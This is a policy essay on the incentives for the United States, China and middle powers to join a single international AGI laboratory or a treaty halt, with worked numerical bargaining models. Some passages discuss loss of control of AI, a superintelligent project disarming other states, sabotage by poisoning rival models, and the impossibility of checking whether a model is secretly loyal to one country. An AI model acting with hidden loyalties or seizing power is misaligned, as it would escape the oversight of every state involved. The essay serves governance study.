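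Under these assumptions, the superpowers race to build artificial superintelligence. One of them may win and dominate the world permanently, or it may lose control of its AI, which could lead to human extinction. Alternatively, a state that sees it is about to lose the race may attack while it still can, which would start a war between major powers. An attack is more likely if progress is easy to predict or if the leading state fails to hide its progress.

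Middle powers have no good strategy in this model, because they are too weak to compete with a superpower or to pressure it into stopping. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding chips or chipmaking equipment, but AI Scenarios expects superpowers to develop their own supply chains within a few years. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but threatening to use them against a data centre would be an unreliable deterrent, because it would be unclear when the threat applied and there would be no room for a limited response.

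The remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower. For this to work, the superpower has to win the AI race, keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war. Even if each of these had an independent 70 per cent chance, all three would happen only about a third of the time. The superpower would then also have to respect the sovereignty of an ally that could no longer resist it.

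The model assumes that there is no treaty, so we can't use it to predict whether one would fail. It describes the future a government would compare with a treaty. For a middle power, that future is so bad that a small share of a laboratory could easily look better. It is also bad for a superpower that doesn't win, but each superpower can hope to win.

This view depends mostly on rapid AI progress. If AI stops improving before it can decide a war between superpowers, no one gets permanent dominance from it. AI Scenarios does not forecast that case in detail, but it mentions new weapons, mass manipulation and extreme concentrations of power as dangers. Income would probably matter more to the leading powers then, since a lead in AI would give them less protection.

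### What the offer is worth to weaker states

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals published since 2023 and reach a similar view of which states would respond to benefits. They regard reducing risk as the main reason to sign an agreement and discuss three additional incentives: a joint research project, the sharing of AI resources and technologies, and access to trade. They describe sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI development.

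They mention one exception, taken from Dennis and colleagues. A state at the forefront may also favor sharing benefits if it wants a larger part of the world market. A country that gets cheap access to American models today may become a paying customer later, and its engineers may never learn to use the Chinese alternative.

This exception gives a leading power a reason to share benefits from its own programme, but little reason to close that programme in return for benefits. A sole laboratory would sell its own frontier products, so no American or Chinese ones would be left to gain market share. Companies could still compete to sell narrow systems and services built around the laboratory's models, but a leading power could encourage them without a dividend.

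Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect leaders to use benefits much as they use foreign aid, as a tool in their competition for influence. They worry that the United States could use sharing to reinforce its hegemony, and that poorer countries could become more dependent on one side or the other. If they are right, a leading power that joined the laboratory would also lose a means of recruiting allies, because a poor country could get its medical AI from the laboratory without doing anything for Washington or Beijing.

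Trade restrictions also depend on the leading powers. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a scheme in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with states that failed to meet international standards. The threat of exclusion could be powerful if the United States and China took part, since few countries could do without both markets. It would be much weaker if only smaller economies joined. In their own recommendations, Scholefield and colleagues say that a treaty would need both leading powers to be effective, and they decline to exempt an international research institute from its rules.

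Weaker states may want more than money, even if a small payment would win their consent. Forethought imagines a future in which the United States produces 99 per cent of the world's output by default and the middle powers are left far behind. A middle power in that position might gladly take a small dividend, but it would have good reason to ask for protection too.

### Who would need compensating at home

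The argument so far has treated the United States and China as if each were a single person. In practice, a dividend would go to a treasury, while particular groups would bear the losses from joining, and some of them could obstruct the treaty.

Companies and their shareholders mainly want money, so a dividend could satisfy them more directly than it could satisfy anyone else, but it might be too small. Suppose investors value a country's frontier AI business at $2 trillion, and the treasury expects a dividend of $50 billion a year. Repaying the investors would take forty years, even if they received the whole dividend and no interest. The government could give them shares in the laboratory instead of cash, but every share it gave away would reduce the public's part of the dividend. Chipmakers might lose less than AI developers, since the laboratory would still need chips.

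The armed forces would get nothing from the dividend unless the treasury chose to spend it on them, and even then the treaty would prevent them from spending it on a frontier programme. Their real compensation would be that the same ban applied to their adversary, but an officer who distrusted the inspectors would see little value in that.

Joining could hurt elected leaders years before it produced any large profits. An American president who signed could face a falling stock market and angry technology workers, while a successor announced the dividend. A formal treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 could block it if all 100 attended. A president would have to compensate enough senators' states and donors to get it approved.

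China's leaders have no such vote to win, but they depend on local officials to carry out their decisions. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would begin by having national regulators enforce a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. A critic who tested the plan against China's political system points out that the state rewards local officials for growth, investment and prestige. They therefore have reason to protect regional champions, such as the AI company iFlytek in Anhui province or the cloud-computing centres in Guizhou.

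The critic compares this with China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017. Officials in Hebei and Shandong, two industrial provinces, under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local factories. They changed their behaviour only when the central government sent its own inspectors. Anhui would gain nothing from a dividend paid to Beijing unless Beijing passed some of it on, and even then Beijing might have to send inspectors.

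The Communist Party would also give up some control. It has committees inside Chinese technology companies and research institutions, and it could hardly expect one in an international laboratory in Singapore. Seats on the laboratory's board might make up for part of this loss, but that would be a form of power-sharing, which a cash dividend can't provide.

### What happens when China needs fewer foreign chips

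The same critic argues that a state has more incentive to leave a treaty as it depends less on others for chips. China still struggles to produce the most advanced chips in large numbers, so it has reason to comply to protect its reputation and access to foreign markets. Once it can make its own chips and its best models have caught up, it will lose less by leaving. The United States is already closer to that position.

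Suppose China would gain 25 a year from its own programme, but would lose 20 a year in chips and trade by leaving the treaty. A dividend of 5 would be enough to keep it in. If better domestic chipmaking cut that loss to 5, the dividend would have to rise to 20. A share that China accepted on signing could therefore become too small a few years later, even if the laboratory had paid every instalment on time.

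This prediction rests on a simple qualitative comparison, and the critic does not measure how strongly chip dependence affects compliance. But it fits the expectation in AI Scenarios that superpowers will soon build their own supply chains. A sole laboratory would weaken the effect somewhat, because even with plenty of chips China could not quickly restart a frontier programme it had closed, and inspectors might notice the attempt.

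The critic still recommends an early commitment to benefit sharing, under which any country or coalition that developed a safe and highly profitable AGI would share at least some of the benefits with all treaty members. This would be part of a larger package that could include sanctions against states that stayed out or left, access to markets and advanced chips, prominent roles in global projects, and exclusive use of the best safety-tested models. Several of these would give China influence or technology as well as income. The critic also suggests that the United States and its leading laboratories may currently be a greater obstacle to an agreement than China. Access to advanced chips is unlikely to persuade them, since American companies already design most of the best ones.

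## The view that leaders would join for control, guarantees or safety, not money

A government that mainly wants security might join a single laboratory even if dividends and chips didn't persuade it. It might join in return for control over how the laboratory used its AI, or for firm guarantees that no one would turn the AI against it. It might also join because it feared the technology itself and saw no other way to make its rival stop developing it.

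### Power instead of money

A government might tighten its safety rules in return for aid or cheap access to foreign AI. Closing its frontier programme would be a much larger sacrifice, because the programme also protects the country against other countries' programmes. Supporters of power-sharing therefore argue that the offer may have to include decision rights, military capability or a copy of the technology, as well as money.

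Suppose the United States decided that China must stop developing extremely advanced AI, and offered it a large share of American AI profits in return. China would have to close its programme first and collect most of the money later. In the meantime, the United States would have sole control of the technology and could stop paying at any time. Offering more money wouldn't help much, because China would doubt that the payments would continue and worry about what else the United States would do with its lead. If relations were bad enough, China might think it safer to attack American data centres than to accept the offer.

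Giving China a copy of the best model's weights would address this doubt most directly. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a government that holds them can run the model without anyone's permission. It can also remove the model's safeguards or train it further, which the treaty exists to prevent. Washington could reduce the danger by handing over a model one to three generations old, or by giving China monitored access to a newer one at restricted speed, but China would then depend on American goodwill again for up-to-date models.

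Security benefits are more varied. A leading AI power could promise to defend another state in a war, perhaps with its own nuclear weapons, or help it against terrorists. It could supply defensive technology, such as early-warning satellites, missile defences and protection against biological weapons. It could also accept verifiable limits on its own AI, for example by not building certain offensive systems or by training its models to refuse orders that would threaten other states. A promise about how foreign leaders would be treated personally might also count as a security benefit.

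Most of these benefits suit an ally better than a rival. An American nuclear guarantee matters a great deal to Japan but very little to China, which mainly fears the United States. Missile defences would protect Chinese cities, but they would also weaken the American deterrent, so Washington would be very unlikely to provide them. Verified limits on offensive AI look more promising, because both powers could accept the same limits without either having to arm the other.

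Decision rights raise a similar difficulty, because only one state can hold a majority of the votes. The laboratory could, however, give both leading powers a veto. A state that wants to be first will want the majority, but one that mainly wants to prevent an attack might accept a veto. A laboratory with two vetoes might get little done, though a government that fears its rival's AI may accept that.

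### An American majority

Forethought proposes a laboratory called "Intelsat for AGI", after an international satellite consortium. The proposal sets out who would control the laboratory, and its dividend formula gives the United States just over half of the equity. The founders would be the United States, its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany).

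Members would need the laboratory's approval to train any model using more than 10^27 operations, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. The laboratory would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do its work. At least one American company might therefore gain from the treaty instead of losing its main business.

Votes would be proportional to equity: 52 per cent for the United States, 15 for the other eight founders together, 10 for countries in good standing (those that have stopped frontier training) and 23 for later buyers. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include the choice of company, the principles that the AI must follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

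How far the two-thirds rule would restrain the United States depends on how the laboratory counted votes. Companies could buy equity but not vote, and the draft treaty promises influence over decisions only to members. If the laboratory counted only equity held by member governments, the American share of the votes would depend on how much the other members had bought.

| Equity bought by governments other than the founders | American share of the votes |
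|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| 11% | 67% |
| 23% | 58% |

On this count the United States could take even major decisions alone until other governments had bought more than 11 per cent of the equity. That might never happen if companies bought most of the shares on sale. Under Forethought's main text, two-thirds of the nine founding members must also agree to a major decision, so any four could block it. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement, and without it America's allies might have no veto in the early years.

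MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, defend weighted votes partly because they would make the project more acceptable to Washington. One vote per country would give about a hundred small states at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. One vote per person would give China about four times as many votes as the United States. It would also reward countries for increasing their populations quickly, which after AGI they might do by creating digital citizens. They would therefore fix the weights in advance, though they admit that the weights could become badly disproportionate as populations changed.

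Voting rights would matter little if the United States could seize the laboratory after it had built AGI. Forethought therefore proposes dividing physical control too. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the laboratory would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and no one could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Taken literally, that rule would let six of America's allies decrypt the weights without American consent.

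### Why the United States might accept

Forethought argues that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly it largely controlled. America's share of the profits isn't among the five inducements Forethought lists.

The closest thing to a financial inducement is that other countries would help to pay. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and thinks governments might find it politically hard to put that much into one project. But it also wants the laboratory to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. If the laboratory spent $3 trillion on a run, the American 52 per cent would come to $1.56 trillion, which is more than the United States would have spent on the $1 trillion run alone. It would be paying more in exchange for a larger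 lead over outsiders.

Two more of the inducements concern talent. Foreign researchers might refuse to help the United States build AGI if they expected it to dominate their own countries afterwards, and an international project could reassure them. The best American researchers might also be more willing to join an international project, and accept its burdensome security rules, than to join a purely national government one.

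Chip supply is another reason to join. The United States would get first access to the most advanced chips, and Forethought suggests that suppliers might even agree to sell chips above a certain level only to the laboratory. They would also agree not to supply countries outside the arrangement that kept training frontier models, potentially including China and Russia. With a larger guaranteed market, the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could expand production. An American government could try to obtain many of these commitments through ordinary diplomacy, but allied governments might want some control over the AI in return.

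The last inducement is that other governments could check any attempt to concentrate power. In a very simple model by MacAskill and Hadshar, each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would have to cooperate to do it, the chance that all four want to is 0.2^4, or 0.16 per cent. The calculation assumes that their ambitions are independent, although allied democracies often elect similar leaders at around the same time. It also applies only to decisions for which the United States needs the others' agreement. A president who worries about a future president may welcome the check as protection, while one who wants to act without others' consent will see it as a drawback.

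Forethought also lists threats by countries in the chip supply chain, but its case depends mostly on what American leaders believe about AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, sharing costs becomes a relatively important reason to join. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so fast that a year brings many years of normal progress, they would accept much larger costs for a favourable outcome. Forethought considers the international project more likely in the second case, where money would matter less, but thinks leaders' actual beliefs will be closer to the first.

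### What the plan offers China

China could join as a non-founding member, with profits in proportion to its investment and the right to buy frontier chips. Like countries in good standing outside the project, it would also receive a promise that no one would use AI to violate its sovereignty. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, even though Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan could still join later, as Chinese Taipei.

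Forethought expects Washington to refuse China a founding seat, and it also prefers a coalition of democracies. MacAskill and Hadshar say they remain reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project. They also think a global democracy would require the United States to give up too much.

China couldn't buy enough votes to block a major decision on its own. Blocking one would take more than a third of the governments' votes, and China would have about 26 per cent even if it bought the whole 23 per cent on sale. The only other voters would be the United States and its eight allies, so China would need support from those allies holding about half of the eight countries' combined stake. It would also have no say in the separate vote among founders, no kill switch and no part of the encrypted weights.

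The plan therefore offers the United States control and China mostly money, access and promises. If leading powers care mainly about control, as much of Forethought's case for American membership assumes, China has little reason to close its programme on these terms. It might join to avoid losing all AI-related trade, the penalty for countries that kept training frontier models. That threat would work best while China still depended on foreign chips. Forethought lists the possibility that China stays out, which could lead to racing or conflict, as a disadvantage compared with a project led by the United Nations.

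If some countries stay outside the project, everyone could be in danger. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government, because its governing board would decide what principles the AI followed and the AI could soon outmatch every other state. Countries without a seat on that board might steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want outsiders to receive both major benefits and believable guarantees of their sovereignty. Benefits alone would probably achieve little, since a state that expects to lose its independence won't put much value on them.

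To win China's consent by offering it power, a laboratory would probably need founding seats for both the United States and China, a veto for each over dangerous uses, and some of its data centres on Chinese soil. China might accept these terms, but they would remove most of what Forethought thinks would attract the United States.

### A danger that both powers fear

A common danger could make this bargaining over control unnecessary, because each power would gain from the other's restraint even if the other gave it nothing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty based on this idea. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty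 would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely.

The United States and China would lead the treaty and form its first Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. While they were the only members, presumably neither could change the rules without the other. Neither would receive a dividend. The draft mentions benefits only for other countries, which might receive security and access to AI computing facilities for permitted uses, and might face sanctions if they refused to join.

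The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a level that many models already exceeded in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Members would first have to find existing AI chips, using purchase records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and their intelligence services. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Existing AI models could stay in use.

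The treaty would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that had previously needed 27 times as much computation. Inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, eventually including ordinary people's computers. Banning research is drastic, but Scher and colleagues think that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers to help enforce the ban.

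Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify accepting these losses, and they cite surveys in which many experts put the chance at around that level.

If states worry about relative gains, a halt has an advantage over a dividend because it creates no new income to divide, so neither government can object that the other gets too much. But a halt would still affect the two countries differently. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint halt would stop China from overtaking, but it would also stop the United States from extending its lead. To agree, Washington would have to value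 safety more than its lead.

Two governments could reach that decision for different reasons. One might fear losing control of AI, and the other mass unemployment or a collapse of nuclear deterrence. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would help with all of these, so the treaty doesn't require both governments to believe that AI could cause human extinction.

The governments would have to be worried, however, and Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to stop. Their draft proposes starting with measures to build confidence and transparency, then adding stronger limits as political will grows. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. This is a much smaller step than inspecting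 each other's data centres.

Leaders who fear AI may also fear losing to a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the same preference. Officials who think this way will not stop alone, but they could agree to a mutual halt, which would remove the danger of defeat along with the danger from AI. Such a halt depends on each side being able to check that the other has stopped, which is why so much of the MIRI draft is about finding and monitoring chips.

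### A halt or a laboratory

Fear of AI is a better argument for a halt than for a single laboratory. Scher and colleagues mention a joint global project among the alternatives to their plan, but reject these because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. An international team would face the same problem as a national one. It might work more carefully without a competitor, but a government that feared extinction would still want a good reason to let it start.

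The laboratory could come after the ban takes effect. Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. By then both leading powers would already have closed their frontier programmes for safety reasons, so the dividend would not have to compensate them for closing them. They would still have to agree on how to divide the proceeds.

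A less severe plan would let both governments become rich while they waited for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends a verified agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The agreement would ban runaway intelligence explosions but allow slower development. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes "economic growth roughly doubling every year" even with the delay. Kokotajlo told Semafor that people who want this growth and abundance need to avoid the risks first.

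If Kokotajlo is right, money and safety are compatible reasons to join, because each country could earn enormous sums from AI under the agreement and would lose them in a catastrophe. But the money would come from each country's own economy, so neither would need a share in a common laboratory to receive it.

### Fear of sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project because the rival might lose control of the AI, which could endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. This fear is their basis for mutual assured AI malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage makes both sides hold back. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being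 destroyed.

The MIRI treaty relies on governments fearing AI, but deterrence by sabotage can work even if they fear only each other. It could restrain a Chinese leadership that dismissed human extinction from AI as science fiction, provided it believed that the United States would act against a threatening Chinese project. It also doesn't require countries to share benefits or sign a treaty.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a series of increasingly severe measures. A state could begin with cyberattacks or by poisoning a model, which means corrupting it during development. In extreme cases, it could destroy data centres or the supply of chips. Nuclear precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. Each target was much weaker than China or the United States is today, or was already at war with the saboteurs,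 so these cases are limited evidence about how two nuclear powers would behave.

For deterrence to be stable, each side must be able to see what the other is building and to damage it. Better security could remove either ability. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage covertly, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that neither power is likely to go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. It argues that the risk would rise if one side's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, because a government might then accept the danger of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The threat of attack is therefore least believable early on, when carrying it out would be safest.

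*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that even if deterrence slowed the race, countries could still build a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend.

A joint laboratory could give the two powers some of the same protection more safely. Chinese engineers working there would learn more about the project than spies could learn about an American company from outside. With data centres in both countries, each government could also shut down part of the project without firing a missile. If deterrence worked, a national programme would be less likely to bring victory, so a government would lose less by giving it up. But a government confident that it could sabotage its rival might see no need for the laboratory, and would keep its own programme just below the level that would provoke an attack.

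### Promises that a dominant state could break

Votes, vetoes and security guarantees are promises, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break them as easily as it could stop paying a dividend. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine that the first project to reach superintelligence might automate at least 99 per cent of the economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a competitor. If one member seized such a project, the others could do little to stop it. Sanctions, a damaged reputation or the loss of a deposit would deter that member only if it still needed other states or they could still punish it. A government that foresaw this might refuse an otherwise attractive agreement, however much money or power it promised.

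Again, one reply is to close the national programmes in reversible stages, but this works only while a restart could still make a difference. If the laboratory's AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a few months, a programme that needed two years to recover would be no protection. Keeping chips ready for a restart also makes cheating easier. Scher and colleagues concede that a state with chips could break out of their treaty quickly, whereas rebuilding the necessary infrastructure after a full shutdown might take a decade or more.

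Divided control is meant to prevent any member from gaining the advantage. With kill switches and split weights, the United States would need its partners' cooperation to use the AI against them. But a data centre normally has to put the weights back together to run the model. From then on, the other members would rely on the security of the hardware inside that building, and half of the computing power would be on American soil, within reach of American troops. An ally's kill switch would help only if it worked before the troops could disconnect it. Strong protection also creates a risk, since a switch that nine governments can use gives each of them, and anyone who hacks one of them, a way to stop the whole project.

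The AI itself might help to keep the promise. Forethought wants the AI's principles to prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions that AGI might allow states to make binding commitments to one another. An AI that refused to help any member dominate the others would be a better guarantee than a signed agreement. At present, though, no one could properly check whether an AI would refuse. Scher and colleagues point out that developers can't adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal, and can't say with certainty how it would act in unfamiliar situations. A Chinese inspector who examined the weights therefore could not rule out that the model was secretly loyal to the United States.

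A halt avoids the problem while it lasts, because no one acquires the advantage, but the problem returns when the members decide to build superintelligence after all. Under Forethought's treaty, the members would have to replace the agreement within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill and Hadshar favour a time limit because people will understand the choices better by then and will have AI to help them. But a country that had closed its programme in return for votes or guarantees would then have to negotiate for them again, possibly with a state that no longer needed its consent.

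## What each state would gain and lose by joining, with numbers

If a government joins the laboratory, it receives a share of the benefits and accepts whatever the laboratory does to its security. If it stays out, it pays for its own programme and may win the race, lose it or suffer a catastrophe along with everyone else. A simple inequality can compare these outcomes in the same units and so determine each state's reservation share, which is the smallest share of the benefits that would make joining worthwhile.

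### The participation rule

A state joins if

c·s·D + G ≥ (1 − r)(pW + (1 − p)L) − rX − k

The left side is the value of joining:

- D is the laboratory's total dividend, after its own costs.
- s is the state's share of that dividend.
- c is the state's trust in the promise, from 0 if it expects to receive nothing to 1 if it expects full payment.
- G is the change in the state's security under the laboratory, compared with today.

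The right side is the value of staying in the race:

- p is the state's chance of winning.
- W and L are the values of winning and losing.
- r is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and X is what the catastrophe would cost the state.
- k is the cost of the national programme.

The reservation share is the value of s that makes the two sides equal:

s = [(1 − r)(pW + (1 − p)L) − rX − k − G] / (c·D)

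If this is zero or less, the state would join without any dividend. A weaker state has no programme, so the right side is just what it would receive while others raced.

All the inputs below are inventions for illustration, not estimates. They show which considerations change the outcome and by how much.

### Money alone

Suppose AI brings the world total gains of 100, whether the two leading powers race or a laboratory does the work. In a race, the winner keeps 60, the other leading power gets 10, and 30 weaker states get 1 each. A programme costs 5. The United States has a 65 per cent chance of winning and China 35 per cent. The example assumes for now that there is no danger, that security doesn't matter, and that everyone trusts the laboratory to pay.

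The United States can expect 0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 10 − 5 = 37.5 from racing, so it needs 37.5 per cent of the dividend to join. China can expect 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 10 − 5 = 22.5, so it needs 22.5 per cent. The weaker states need 1 per cent each. These shares add up to 90 per cent, so a bargain is possible. The remaining 10 per cent equals what the two powers would have spent on racing. If they split it equally, the United States would get 42.5 per cent and China 27.5 per cent.

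The odds of winning don't affect whether this bargain is possible. Each percentage point added to the American chance of winning raises the smallest share the United States would accept by half a point and lowers China's by the same amount, so the total the two states require stays the same.

The surplus is small, though, and a delay could eliminate it. If governments discount future income at 5 per cent a year and the laboratory earned the same money as a race but just over two years later, that money would be worth 90 today rather than 100. MAGIC's requirement that each system be proved safe could cause a much longer delay.

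Doubt about payment weakens the case for joining even more. Suppose the United States' trust that it will be paid is 0.9 and every other state's is 0.7, perhaps because the United States expects more influence over the laboratory.

| | Share needed with full trust | Share needed with these doubts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| China | 22.5% | 32.1% |
| 30 weaker states together | 30% | 42.9% |
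| Total | 90% | 116.7% |

The bargain would leave the world better off by 10, but it fails because states would need shares totalling 117 per cent of the laboratory's income to join. If every state had the same level of trust, it would have to be at least 0.9 for the bargain to work. Offering one doubtful member a larger share only takes it from another. Paying some of the money early would help more.

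How much racing wastes depends on AI's cost relative to its gains. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites an estimate that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and a forecast of about $200 billion a year in private investment. On those figures, investment is roughly 1 per cent of the gains, while the two programmes in the example cost 10 per cent. Both figures date from 2023, and spending plans have grown much more ambitious since. The Chinese company Alibaba alone announced over $53 billion of investment with its plan for superintelligence, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. If investment reached $1 trillion a year, which is what Forethought expects one training run to cost by the end of the decade, it would be 4 to 6 per cent of the estimated gains.

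If the programmes cost only 0.5 each, the surplus would shrink to 1, and the bargain would need trust of 0.99 from everyone. If they cost 15 each, the surplus would be 30, and trust of 0.7 would be enough. A purely financial bargain is therefore easiest to reach if AI is expensive to develop and brings modest returns.

The estimate of $17.1–25.6 trillion also covers value to the whole economy, not just what a laboratory could distribute. Much of that value would go to customers who pay less for AI than it is worth to them. A laboratory that gave away its medical discoveries would collect even less. Members would still benefit from using those discoveries, so a government should count that benefit as part of D, but a finance ministry might not.

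### Adding security

Suppose everyone trusts the laboratory again, but winning the race also gives a leading power security worth 100, and losing reduces its security by 100. Victory is then worth 160 and defeat −90.

A neutral laboratory would leave both powers as secure as they are today, so G is zero. The United States can expect 0.65 × 160 − 0.35 × 90 − 5 = 67.5 from racing, so it would need 67.5 per cent of the dividend to join. China can expect 0.35 × 160 − 0.65 × 90 − 5 = −7.5. It would join even without a share of the dividend, because the laboratory would protect it from a race it would probably lose.

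A bargain is still barely possible. The United States and the weaker states would take 97.5 per cent of the benefits, leaving China at most 2.5 per cent. Forethought's plan gives the United States 52 per cent, which would be too little to persuade it to join a neutral laboratory, but the plan also gives it considerable control.

A laboratory under American control reverses the positions. If it gives the United States the same security as winning the race and harms China as much as losing, China would need 92.5 per cent of the dividend (100 minus 7.5) to be no worse off than in a race. Adding the weaker states' 30 per cent brings the total to 122.5 per cent, which is more than the laboratory earns.

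The United States would give up its entire dividend and pay another 32.5 for control, so in principle it could cover the shortfall of 22.5 from its own treasury. But China would be accepting domination in return for a promise that the United States could then easily break. If China's trust in that promise fell even slightly, to 0.9, the shortfall would rise to nearly 33, more than the United States would be willing to pay.

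In these examples, security affects who has to receive the money but not the total available, because one power's gain is the other's loss. The effect grows with the amount at stake.

| Value of security to winner, and cost to loser | Neutral laboratory: US / China | American-controlled laboratory: US / China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% / 22.5% | 37.5% / 22.5% |
| 20 | 43.5% / 16.5% | 23.5% / 36.5% |
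| 50 | 52.5% / 7.5% | 2.5% / 57.5% |
| 100 | 67.5% / 0 | 0 / 92.5% |

The dividend could persuade China to accept even American control at a stake of 20 or 50, and up to a stake of about 68. At that level, China and the weaker states would need the whole dividend.

The stake may be nearer 20 than 100. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A government could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, and its rival could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. So even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. *Against racing to AGI* also doubts that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and concludes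 that, given the dangers, racing is in nobody's interest.

A government would apply the rule using its own beliefs, however, and Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that even an unfounded fear of such a strike could motivate a preventive attack. The same fear would lead China to demand more in return for joining an American-controlled laboratory.

### The size of the American lead

Once security matters, the bargain depends heavily on who expects to win. With a security stake of 100, a neutral laboratory and even odds, the United States and China would each want 30 per cent of the dividend. Each extra percentage point on the American chance of winning adds 2.5 points to the American reservation share, so at a 66 per cent chance the United States would want 70 per cent. The weaker states' 30 per cent would take the rest, leaving China nothing. If the American chance were any higher,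 China would have to pay to join.

The actual odds are hard to judge. The Korea Times puts the American and Chinese shares of computing capacity at 75 and 15 per cent. If each power's chance of winning were proportional to its capacity, the United States would have an 83 per cent chance and would want 113 per cent of the dividend, which is more than any neutral laboratory could pay.

Other evidence suggests a smaller lead. Scher and colleagues, for example, estimated that China was six months behind. The critic of *A Narrow Path* noted in 2025 that the Chinese models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 were catching up with much larger Western models, though they were trained with far less computation. A six-month lead might matter very little unless AI research suddenly accelerated, in which case it could decide the race.

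The two governments may also disagree about their odds of winning the race. If Washington thinks it has a 75 per cent chance and Beijing thinks the race is even, their reservation shares are 92.5 and 30 per cent. These total more than 100 per cent, so no division of the dividend would satisfy both, even if both estimates are sincere.

### Adding danger

Suppose the race also carries a risk of a catastrophe in which each leading power would lose 200, twice the world's total gains from AI. Assume that the laboratory is neutral and, for now, that it is perfectly safe. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, racing is worth 0.9 × 72.5 − 0.1 × 200 − 5 = 40.25 to the United States, where 72.5 is its expected prize if there is no catastrophe.

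| Risk of catastrophe in a race | American reservation share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 15% | 27% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 25% | 0 |

China would join without any share of the dividend at every level of risk. At a 10 per cent risk, the United States and the weaker states together need about 70 per cent of the dividend, even if the weaker states still want their full 30, so almost 30 per cent is left to improve China's terms. Risk can also offset a large lead. At a 15 per cent risk, a United States with an 83 per cent chance of winning would accept about 66 per cent of the dividend.

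The loss a state assigns to a catastrophe, X, matters as much as the risk of one. If the United States put that loss at 2,000 rather than 200, a risk of just over 3 per cent would be enough for it to join even if offered nothing in return.

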